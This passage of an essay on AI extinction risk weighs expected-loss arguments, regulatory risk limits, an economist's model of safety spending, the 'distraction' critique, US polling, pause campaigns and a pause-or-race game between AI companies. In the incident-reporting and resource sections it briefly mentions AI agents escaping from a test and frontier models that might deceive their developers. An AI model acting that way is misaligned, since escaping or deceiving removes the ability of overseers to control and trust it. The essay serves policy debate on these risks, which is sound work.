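Suppose nobody can narrow down the probability. Governments and donors still have to decide how much effort to put into preventing extinction and how much into the harms that AI already does. The usual case for putting extinction first multiplies the chance of the disaster by the number of people it would kill. With a 1% chance and a world population of 8.2 billion, the United Nations' figure for 2024, the sum is

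0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million

That is an expected loss of 82 million deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. ("Expected" is a statistician's word for an average over all the possible outcomes. Nobody predicts 82 million deaths, since in this sum AI kills either everyone or no one.)

If the risk of extinction is 10%, the expected loss is 820 million lives. If it is 0.01%, which is LeCun's upper limit, the expected loss is 820,000, fewer than the number of people who die on the world's roads in a year. The expected loss therefore varies at least a thousandfold depending on whose estimate is used.

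Even a reader who is sure of the probability should not rank problems by this sum alone, because it includes only deaths, and most of the harm AI does today is of other kinds. The total does not change when a bank's software rejects a qualified applicant or a scammer uses a cloned voice to steal a pensioner's savings. These harms are also certain, and they often fall on people who were already badly off.

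The sum also measures the size of the problem, not how far work on it can lower the risk. A programme that cuts the risk from 1% to 0.99% saves 820,000 expected lives. The benefit of adding researchers depends largely on how many are already working on the problem, because the first ones usually find the easier answers and later ones add less.

Counting future generations strengthens the case for putting extinction risk first. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war prevents all the people who might have lived afterwards. Many people reject that view and feel no duty to bring anyone into existence. But the 82 million includes only people alive now, so the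 case for prioritizing extinction risk can be made without Parfit's view.

### When a tiny chance of a huge loss proves too much

Critics object that this kind of reasoning can justify anything. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a story about a mugger who has forgotten his weapon, so he promises to come back tomorrow with a reward if you hand over your wallet. You don't believe him, so he raises the offer until handing it over seems worthwhile even if the chance that he is honest is one in a quadrillion. This reasoning has gone wrong somewhere, and arguments about AI can go wrong in the same way. If the future might hold trillions of people, an advocate can assume a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction and still calculate a large expected loss.

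The Pascal's mugging objection fails against a 1% risk to people alive today. Homeowners reasonably insure against fire, although the chance of one in any given year is well under 1%. The number of living people also limits the possible loss, whereas the mugger can promise a payoff of any size. If the chance of extinction were one in a billion, the expected loss would be about eight lives, and the argument for giving AI priority would rightly fail.

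Part of the objection still holds. Someone who believes in a 1% risk may be asked to fund a project with a one in ten million chance of making the difference, and that decision again depends on a tiny, guessed probability. Someone else could just as easily claim a 1% chance that halting AI dooms humanity by denying it the means to stop a later plague. An estimate deserves weight only if evidence supports it, so the break-in at Hugging Face matters more to this argument than another expert's percentage.

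### The risks that regulators accept

Governments already set limits on acceptable risk, at least for machines they understand, and usually state them per year or per hour. A 1% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year.

| Regulator | Event | Limit or goal |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Reactor accident promptly kills an average person living nearby | About 1 in 2 million a year |
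| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Severe damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| UK Health and Safety Executive | Industrial hazard kills a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| UK Health and Safety Executive | One industrial accident kills 50 people or more | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| US Federal Aviation Administration | A system failure that would bring down an airliner | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |

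A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 is five times what the British regulator tolerates for an accident that kills fifty people, and extinction would kill about 160 million times as many. The aviation limit is stricter. An airliner that just met the limit and flew nonstop for ten years would have about a 1 in 11,000 chance of the failure in question.

Regulators weigh a medicine's harms against its benefits rather than setting a fixed limit on risk. In April 2021 US authorities paused a Covid vaccine after six cases of a rare clotting disorder in nearly seven million doses, then lifted the pause ten days later when they judged that the vaccine did more good than harm. They approve cancer drugs with far worse side effects for patients who would otherwise die and who choose to take them, whereas nobody has asked the world's population whether it accepts the risk from AI.

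The comparison with aircraft has a weakness. Engineers reach a figure like one in a billion by testing parts and studying service records, while the 1% for AI is based on no comparable evidence. But aviation regulators make the manufacturer supply evidence of safety before an aircraft carries passengers, so missing evidence doesn't count as a sign of safety. That requirement seems a better lesson for AI than any particular number.

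LeCun's sceptical estimate of 0.01%, spread over ten years, is 1 in 100,000 a year. The Health and Safety Executive tolerates even that level of risk to a member of the public only if the operator has already done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it.

### What an economist would pay

Limits like these don't help in choosing a budget. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones of Stanford tries to calculate one with standard economic tools. He starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is ten to twenty years away, the same sum comes to between 5% and 10% of income a year.

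Jones uses Covid-19 to check whether people really behave like this. The disease killed about 0.3% of those at risk, by his figures, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit it. He claims only that a rich country has already made a sacrifice on this scale, not that 4% was the right amount.

His model has one typical person, who divides an income between consumption, *c*, and spending to reduce the risk, *x*. A single danger of extinction arrives at the end of a period, ten years in the main version. The person chooses *x* to get the highest value of

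u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending *x*, V is the value of the life that follows if all goes well, and β shrinks that value a little because it lies in the future. The person should keep spending on safety until one more dollar of it brings no more benefit than a dollar of consumption. Jones rearranges that condition into a formula for *s*, the share of income to spend:

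s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones uses 0.01 as a cautious first estimate. He sets the risk at 1% and values a life at $10 million, which is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 1.8%, so spending should be a little under 2% of GDP on these assumptions.

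In the fuller version, Jones also assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The next table shows the result when he changes one input at a time.

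| Change to the main version | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Jones's typical person does better to spend nothing on reducing the risk if that risk is only 0.1%, or if the spending is five times less effective than Jones assumes. To account for this uncertainty, he ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including a risk between zero and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

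These large figures don't fit well with the value Jones puts on a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates the fall in risk, but he appears to weigh only one year of lost consumption against the benefit. If that reading is right, the 15.8% and the 8.1% are both much too high.

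A simpler test uses only the monetary value of a life, here about $10 million. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $8,500, which is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.915%. Nobody knows whether money can do that. Spending a billion dollars a year is much easier to justify, because over ten years it would need to lower the risk by only about three in a million, even counting only American lives.

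Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones would spend at least 1% of US GDP, more than $310 billion a year. Jones also told him that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The second claim is much safer than the first, because it holds even if only the early and probably cheaper measures work.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) use a different method and also get a large figure. They imagine a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and can buy complete protection from the risk. Even if the risk is about 1%, near the bottom of the experts' range, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, for ever. But they also assume that safe AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, so the planner is protecting extraordinary wealth as well as lives. Their figure is what complete protection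 would be worth. No such protection is available, and it can be worth far more than it is sensible to spend looking for it.

### The charge of distraction

Some of the best-known critics of the AI industry would object to the question, because they think talk of extinction is itself harmful. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper, which warned about the harms of ever larger language models. The 2023 pause letter cited the paper in support, but within days the four rejected the letter in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded.

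"It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse," they wrote. They said the letter ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They also thought that talk of powerful digital minds hides who is responsible, because people who see the machine as the agent may forget the company that built it and chose how to use it. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

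Other critics have added discrimination, fraud and job losses to the list. *Nature* wrote in a June 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

The objection to focusing on extinction risk combines two claims. The first is that the danger is imaginary, so any attention to it is wasted. The second is that attention to extinction risk draws attention away from present harms, which could be true even if the danger is real. Researchers can test this second claim because it is about cause and effect. Attention is limited, but a person who starts worrying about AI takeover may spend less time thinking about asteroids or sport, and no less thinking about biased software. The new worry might even make that person more suspicious of AI in general.

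Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments in the first half of 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 3,000 split evenly between the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

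The frightening headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third. If the critics were right, those ratings should have fallen. The 0.12 increase, however, could easily be chance once the researchers allow for the number of comparisons they made.

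In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after the same adjustment. The third experiment, which had more American participants, found no such drop. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing the immediate harms than the existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

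This is good evidence against the idea that readers can worry about only one AI danger. But it comes from a few minutes of reading by paid volunteers, and several years of headlines might have a different effect. People could also rate every danger highly, while a legislator with time for one bill, or a donor with one grant, has to leave something out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same reservation and notes that other researchers believe influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible.

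### Legislators and funders

Most AI legislation in the United States has been about harms that already exist. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counts 136 AI laws that states had passed by November of that year, 65 of them about deepfakes. Among the bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), 2.9% were about frontier or foundation models and 5.4% were classed as AI safety, compared with 9.6% about employment alone.

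The pattern held in 2026. Brennen (2026) reports in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that states had enacted 109 more AI laws by 1 July, and that companion chatbots were the most common subject. California and New York had passed safety laws for frontier developers the year before, and only Illinois looked likely to join them.

Brennen describes the "near total collapse" of broad laws against discrimination by algorithms, one of the harms on the critics' list. Colorado's legislators cut back that state's law after years of argument. Gebru and Bender feared this sort of defeat, but Brennen doesn't connect it with talk of extinction. He thinks pressure from the Trump administration, which has tried to stop states from regulating AI, probably influenced which laws states passed in 2026.

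In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) concludes that AI's promised benefits also pushed present harms aside in six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. Most of the witnesses came from technology companies. Witnesses spoke of curing cancer and solving climate change, and senators repeated these hopes without the qualifications. The promised benefits did not help the extinction argument either, since the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said a pause was not going to happen. Leach's study is one critic's reading of the transcripts, but *Regulating AI* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in the states, where official discussions of AI in government services covered its benefits more often (83%) than its risks (58%).

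The British government's AI safety summit in November 2023 is a better example for the critics. Three of its four round tables on risk were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, while the fourth covered everything from elections to fairness. The organisers said existing international and domestic processes were the best place to deal with present harms. That division of labour is defensible, but it put those harms lower on the summit's agenda.

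Counts of laws are limited evidence, because a single bill on frontier AI can take up more of a legislature's time than ten bills on deepfakes. The counts also don't show what states would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. But they do rule out the strongest version of the complaint, that fear of extinction keeps legislatures from addressing any other harm from AI.

The funding gives a similar impression. Ten American foundations have pledged $500 million over five years for work on AI and democracy, jobs, education, the arts and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The first grants came to more than $18 million. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists among them $500,000 for TechEquity to hold technology companies accountable for their effects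 on the economy. Gebru's institute received $1.1 million from Ford in August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction.

Work on catastrophic risk mostly relies on different donors from work on AI's present harms. The grants in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* include $5.4 million for an AI governance programme at Oxford and $3 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI. If the donors had not been concerned about extinction, they might have given some of that money to work on AI's present harms, but they might equally have given it to work on malaria, which Open Philanthropy also funds.

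### What serves both causes, and what doesn't

People worried about extinction and critics focused on present harms can work together on any laws they both want without settling whose fear is more reasonable. The critics called in their statement for transparency and for companies to be held accountable for what their systems produce, and people worried about extinction want both.

Independent audits are the clearest case. The Illinois bill would have outsiders audit frontier models every year. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a California bill that would require independent audits of companion chatbots for dangers to children. The auditors would look for different things, but both would need access to a company's systems and the freedom to report what the company would rather keep quiet, so a state that learns to run one kind of audit will find the other easier.

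Incident reports also help both causes. California already requires frontier developers to tell regulators about critical safety failures, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. A wider duty could cover wrongful arrests and large frauds as well as AI agents that escape from a test, and the resulting record would replace some of the guesswork about probability.

Liability works less evenly against present harms and extinction. A 2025 California law stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, which is very close to what Gebru and her colleagues wanted. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company good reason to prevent fraud or a modest accident, but much less reason to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Even a company bankrupted by a smaller catastrophe couldn't pay for all the damage. Lawsuits over small failures might still make companies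 more careful before a large one.

The two kinds of danger can also worsen each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from today's systems could increase other threats to humanity. For instance, a country whose citizens no longer believe anything they read would struggle to respond to a pandemic or a rogue AI. On that view, some work on present harms also helps prevent extinction. The paper describes possible mechanisms but does not estimate how much they matter.

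Some measures address only one of the two dangers. A pause on the largest training runs wouldn't help someone rejected for a job by an old, simple program, and a strict law on hiring software wouldn't slow the race to superintelligence. Inspectors who can test whether a frontier model deceives its developers are also rare and expensive, and a regulator that hires one for that work can't send her to examine a bank's lending system. The size of the extinction risk does matter when dividing such limited resources. If it is 1% or more, there is a strong case for putting a good share of the scarce experts and new money into preventing extinction, provided they can be put to good use. If it is 0.01%, that case is much weaker, and the rejected job applicant has a better claim to those resources.

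Concentrated power is the hardest case, because the two groups can want opposite things. If governments let only a few closely watched companies build the most capable systems, they have fewer places to inspect and a better chance of stopping a dangerous project. But those companies would also hold even more of the power that Gebru and her colleagues complained about. Letting anyone download and modify the models spreads that power, but no one can recall a model once thousands of people have a copy.

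## What does the public want?

In a September 2026 poll of US adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

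Numbers like these are not necessarily a mandate for a pause. People can think AI is dangerous without wanting to slow it down, and those who do want to slow it down may still vote on other issues, such as petrol prices.

### How many people fear for humanity

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of US adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. This included 38% who were "very concerned" and 35% who were "somewhat concerned", according to *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* by the Lebanese site Al-Ahed News. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 people from 24 to 27 September.

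How concerned people are doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is, though. A person who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably be very concerned, and one who has hardly thought about it might say "somewhat" to be on the safe side. The 38% is probably a better guide to how many people take the danger seriously. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others.

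The London research firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults how big the risk is, in a poll for Politico from 13 to 15 September, within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together they make up the 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), though the largest group in that total chose "moderate".

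Gallup's yearly question is broader and allows a middle answer. Gallup (2026) found that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, and 52% think it does equal amounts of each. Without the middle answer, many of that 52% would have had to choose between more harm and more good.

Politicians who fear extinction often quote polls about other AI issues. In a Senate speech on 2 December, Bernie Sanders called the future of the human race his greatest concern, according to Yeni Safak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* reported that he also said 70% of Americans oppose data centres in their communities and 81% think Congress does too little to regulate AI, but neither figure measures public concern about extinction.

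### Slowing, pausing and stopping

A majority already thought AI was moving too fast before the alarms of the summer. In the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a survey from 17 to 23 February, 63% said "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". The Hugging Face break-in and the warnings from inside Anthropic came between that survey and AP-NORC's, yet the share hardly moved. (Pew also recorded 16% as unsure, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.)

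The gap between the parties may have grown. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. Between the two polls, Trump loudly opposed a slowdown, and some Republicans may have followed him, though a difference between the pollsters' methods could also explain part of the change.

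People can say that AI is moving too fast without supporting any particular remedy. In a four-day poll that ended on 20 September, Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults whether slowing AI development would be a good thing. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% said yes and 13% said it would be bad. A week earlier, Public First had asked about a pause, and 48% wanted one while 31% wanted development to continue. Opposition to a pause was more than twice as high as opposition to a slowdown, although fewer people were unsure in the poll about a pause.

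A complete stop is less popular. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded from its September poll that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters prefer required safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban. The institute campaigns for caution, so it had no obvious motive to make a ban look unpopular.

Evidence from outside the United States is older and mostly about regulation. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that the accounting firm KPMG found 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation necessary, and that a separate survey found 62% of British adults wanted laws on its use. Fewer than half of the British, Japanese and American respondents in KPMG's study were confident their government could regulate AI, compared with 86% in China. That makes it risky to assume that Europeans or Asians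 would support a pause because Americans do.

### What happens when the question changes

In September 2026, more than two-thirds of US voters agreed with the Sanders–Casar proposal to pause AI development until guardrails are in place and to ban superintelligence, Common Dreams reported. That is about twenty points above the 48% who chose a pause in Public First's poll the same month. The samples differ, but mentioning guardrails probably raised support because it gives the pause a purpose and an end point.

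A poll question can also make caution almost impossible to reject by pairing speed with mistakes, which few people will defend. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% said businesses should get AI right even if progress is slower, while 23% favoured moving fast despite errors, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025).

Politicians who oppose a slowdown usually mention China, so pollsters have also asked about international competition. Reuters and Ipsos asked the same 1,277 people whether it mattered more to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Respondents chose safety by 73% to 23%. The share who chose staying ahead was ten points higher than the share who had called a slowdown bad, so mentioning competition may have swayed some people, but a large majority still chose safety.

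In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute polled 1,040 Americans about AI and competition with China. Half wanted the US to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted the US to build such systems as fast as possible to outpace China, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. The institute also asked the same respondents to choose between "a careful controlled approach" and being the first country to get extremely powerful AI, and 75% of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach.

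| Poll | Cautious answer | Less cautious answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About right, or too slow | 64% to 35% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Slowing AI would be good | Slowing AI would be bad | 55% to 13% |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | Pause AI development | Continue | 48% to 31% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Develop AI safely and responsibly | Stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% to 23% |
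| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Stop any country building powerful AI, through safety rules | Outpace China as fast as possible | 50% to 23% |

The China questions are all flawed because they let people choose safety without saying what they would give up for it. A voter who chose "safely and responsibly" could answer yes or no to the harder question of whether America should stop while China carries on.

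People also tell pollsters that they fear losing work to AI, but The Argument, a magazine that runs its own polls, found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries except software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. People may also be reluctant to restrict AI because they hope to benefit from it, since the Americans in the CBS poll were optimistic about what it could do for science.

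### The November midterms

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. They sided against the industry on all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures. Some banned data centres or suspended construction, while others limited energy use, required a public vote before building or were only advisory. Counts vary between trackers, and Sanders puts the result at 46 communities out of 47.

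These were places where somebody had cared enough to get a measure onto the ballot, so the results probably exaggerate national feeling, though not enormously. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reported that 76% of voters in NBC's exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

The most quoted number of the election came from the same exit poll: 56% of voters said the issue was a "crucial" (23%) or "major" (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin describe the question as being about data centres, while other reports say it covered "AI and data centers". Even with the broader wording, a voter angry about an electricity bill and one afraid of extinction would have given the same answer.

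*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) concludes that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI. That is fair if it means doing something about AI, but a mandate for a pause would need better evidence. Voters can consider an issue a major factor without it deciding their vote, and the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue.

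The best evidence on motives comes from a survey that let people answer in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports the results from 1,000 American adults questioned in August. Sixty-five percent opposed data centres in their communities, as did 52% of Republicans. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, the only one of these categories where fear of extinction would fit. The respondent quoted for that category wanted AI "proven safe" before any massive deployment, which could refer to almost any danger.

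Very little of the vote seems to have been about extinction. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said data centres stand for voters' fear of losing their jobs, rising energy prices and the corruption of "Big Tech oligarchs". But the votes reflected more than local concerns. CBS found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose a data centre nearby, while those who expect it to help society are more open to one.

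It is uncertain whether the issue won seats. The August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after the researchers allowed for party and ideology, but this correlation can't show that data centres changed anyone's vote. There is clearer evidence that politicians noticed. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had predicted that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. He still lost to a Democrat, who said the pause existed "in name only".

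### Campaigning for a freeze

Campaign groups have their own views on what moves people. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) describes an advertising campaign on which the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, spent $8 million. One advertisement asks whether children will grow up with real friends and teachers, and another praises the hands that built America. Both call for AI to be regulated or for people to have a say in it. The lines Combs quotes don't mention extinction, although it is one of the institute's main concerns.

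PauseAI talks about extinction more openly. Its volunteers protest outside AI companies and write to legislators, hoping enough governments will come to favour a treaty. In August 2025 its British branch published a letter in which 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge. This approach depends on persuading a fairly small number of politicians, so it can work even when most voters are focused on other issues.

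Irreplaceable, an American group, wants a mass movement. It started on 28 August 2026 with veterans of climate campaigns, and in December it launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists nurses, environmentalists and the Women's March among the group's partners for a national walkout on 20 October. In the slogan, supporters refused to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives".

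Phil Aroneanu, the group's director, told the Associated Press (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026) that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws. He also thinks the position of politicians who want no restrictions will "break dramatically" once constituents push hard enough. Abbott's reversal suggests he is at least partly right. But a coalition that forms around jobs and electricity bills may dissolve once Congress acts on those issues.

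Critics doubt that the movement is as spontaneous as it looks. A hostile Protos article, *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*, notes that Irreplaceable pays organisers $2,000 a week, does not name its donors and has a strategist who also works for the Center for AI Safety. Voters deserve to know who funds the campaign, but its use of paid staff doesn't invalidate the polls.

Irreplaceable modelled itself on the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, called for the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her plan was easy to understand. According to The Nation's *Freeze AI!* (2026), activists put it on the ballot in three districts of western Massachusetts, where 59% voted in favour. Similar propositions then went before about a third of the American electorate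 and passed almost everywhere. In June 1982 an estimated one million people marched to New York's Central Park.

According to Irreplaceable, Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink", but this account leaves out several years. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one, and new American missiles arrived in Europe that autumn. Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984. He and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles in 1987. Admirers of the movement say it pushed Reagan towards talks, while many conservatives credit his military build-up. *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, 2026) repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

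The campaigners never got their freeze, but they may have helped to bring about arms control, and many opponents of the AI race would happily settle for the equivalent. But seven years passed between Forsberg's call and the treaty, which is a long time for anyone who expects superintelligence by 2030. The ballots also differ, since people in the 1980s voted on the arms race itself and people in 2026 voted on buildings near their homes. Forsberg's proposal applied to both superpowers from the start, while the slogan "Freeze AI Now" leaves open what China would have to do.

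### Should the majority decide?

Even if the polls are accurate, it might be foolish to follow them, because most people know little about AI and are often bad at judging technical risks. Many people fear nuclear power more than coal, though coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity. Very few AI researchers share the near-certainty of doom that 17% of people expressed in Public First's poll.

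Public concern about AI has not risen steadily as the technology has advanced. The share of Americans in Gallup's surveys who saw more harm than good in AI fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, while the systems became much more capable, then rose to 39% in 2026. The fall may have happened because people used chatbots and nothing terrible followed. That reaction is understandable, but experience with chatbots is weak evidence about superintelligence.

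This is a good reason not to take an estimate of the risk from a poll, but a weaker reason to ignore what people want done about the risk. A surgeon knows more than the patient about the odds of an operation, but the patient decides whether they are good enough, because the patient is the one who might die. Similarly, researchers can argue over whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10%, and the public can reasonably find either unacceptable.

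Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* made a political version of this argument in 2023, when 72% of voters in a YouGov poll of 1,001 people preferred to slow AI down. It argued that nobody elected the executives building AI, and that the government's job is to protect voters' interests rather than the executives'. This argument doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. It would apply even if the companies were right that the risk is worth taking, because they would still be risking other people's lives.

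The comparison to surgery has problems. A patient can refuse treatment without affecting other patients, but a country can't halt AI only for those who object. If everyone had a veto, nobody could build a power station either, so consent has to mean something like a fair collective decision. Halting AI also harms people, such as those with diseases it might have helped to cure. Defenders can reply that creating a danger is worse than failing to provide a benefit, but philosophers are divided over that distinction.

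If consent matters, campaigners can't cite only the poll answers they like. Most Americans favour safety standards and a slower pace. But Americans are closer to evenly split on a pause and prefer safeguards to a ban, so the argument from consent supports Dario Amodei's position on pacing better than a permanent prohibition. It doesn't support Trump's approach, since 67% of adults in AP-NORC's poll disapproved of his handling of AI. Even a large American majority for racing ahead would not be consent, because about 96% of the people at risk live in other countries.

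## Can one company slow down on its own?

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and so do the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. JD Vance told them, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." So why don't they slow down?

Vance's reply is partly persuasive. No law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to train another model, and arms dealers also justify their work by saying that someone else would do it anyway. But sometimes that is true. If one company stops and the others carry on, most of the danger remains, and the company that worried about it has less influence over what happens next. An article on the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reports that everyone its author speaks to expects rival companies to keep going if theirs pauses. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted by The Week, calls this a classic "prisoner's dilemma", in which everybody would gain from slowing down but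 each company has a strong incentive not to. Whether he is right depends on what each company stands to gain or lose.

### A game for two companies

In this example, two AI companies each decide whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for the company making the choice, counting both its profits and its own people's chances of survival.

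| | The other company pauses | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

A company whose rival pauses does better by pausing too (4 against 3). If the rival races, it does better by racing (2 against 1). The right choice therefore depends on how likely the rival is to pause. If that probability is *p*, the average payoffs are

pause: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

race: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

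Pausing is the better choice whenever *p* is above 50%. If the two companies trust each other, both will pause and get 4 each; otherwise both will race and get 2 each, although neither wants that result. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner would capture the whole market, racing brings 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p. That is one point more than pausing, whatever the value of *p*. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, so both companies race and get 2 each. Trust doesn't help, because even a company that is certain its rival will pause does better by racing.

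The right policy depends on which game the companies are in. In the assurance game, they need good reason to believe each other, so public commitments and inspectors with access to both companies might be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone outside the race, usually a government, has to change the payoffs. A fine of more than one point on any company that races would make pausing the better choice whatever its rival does.

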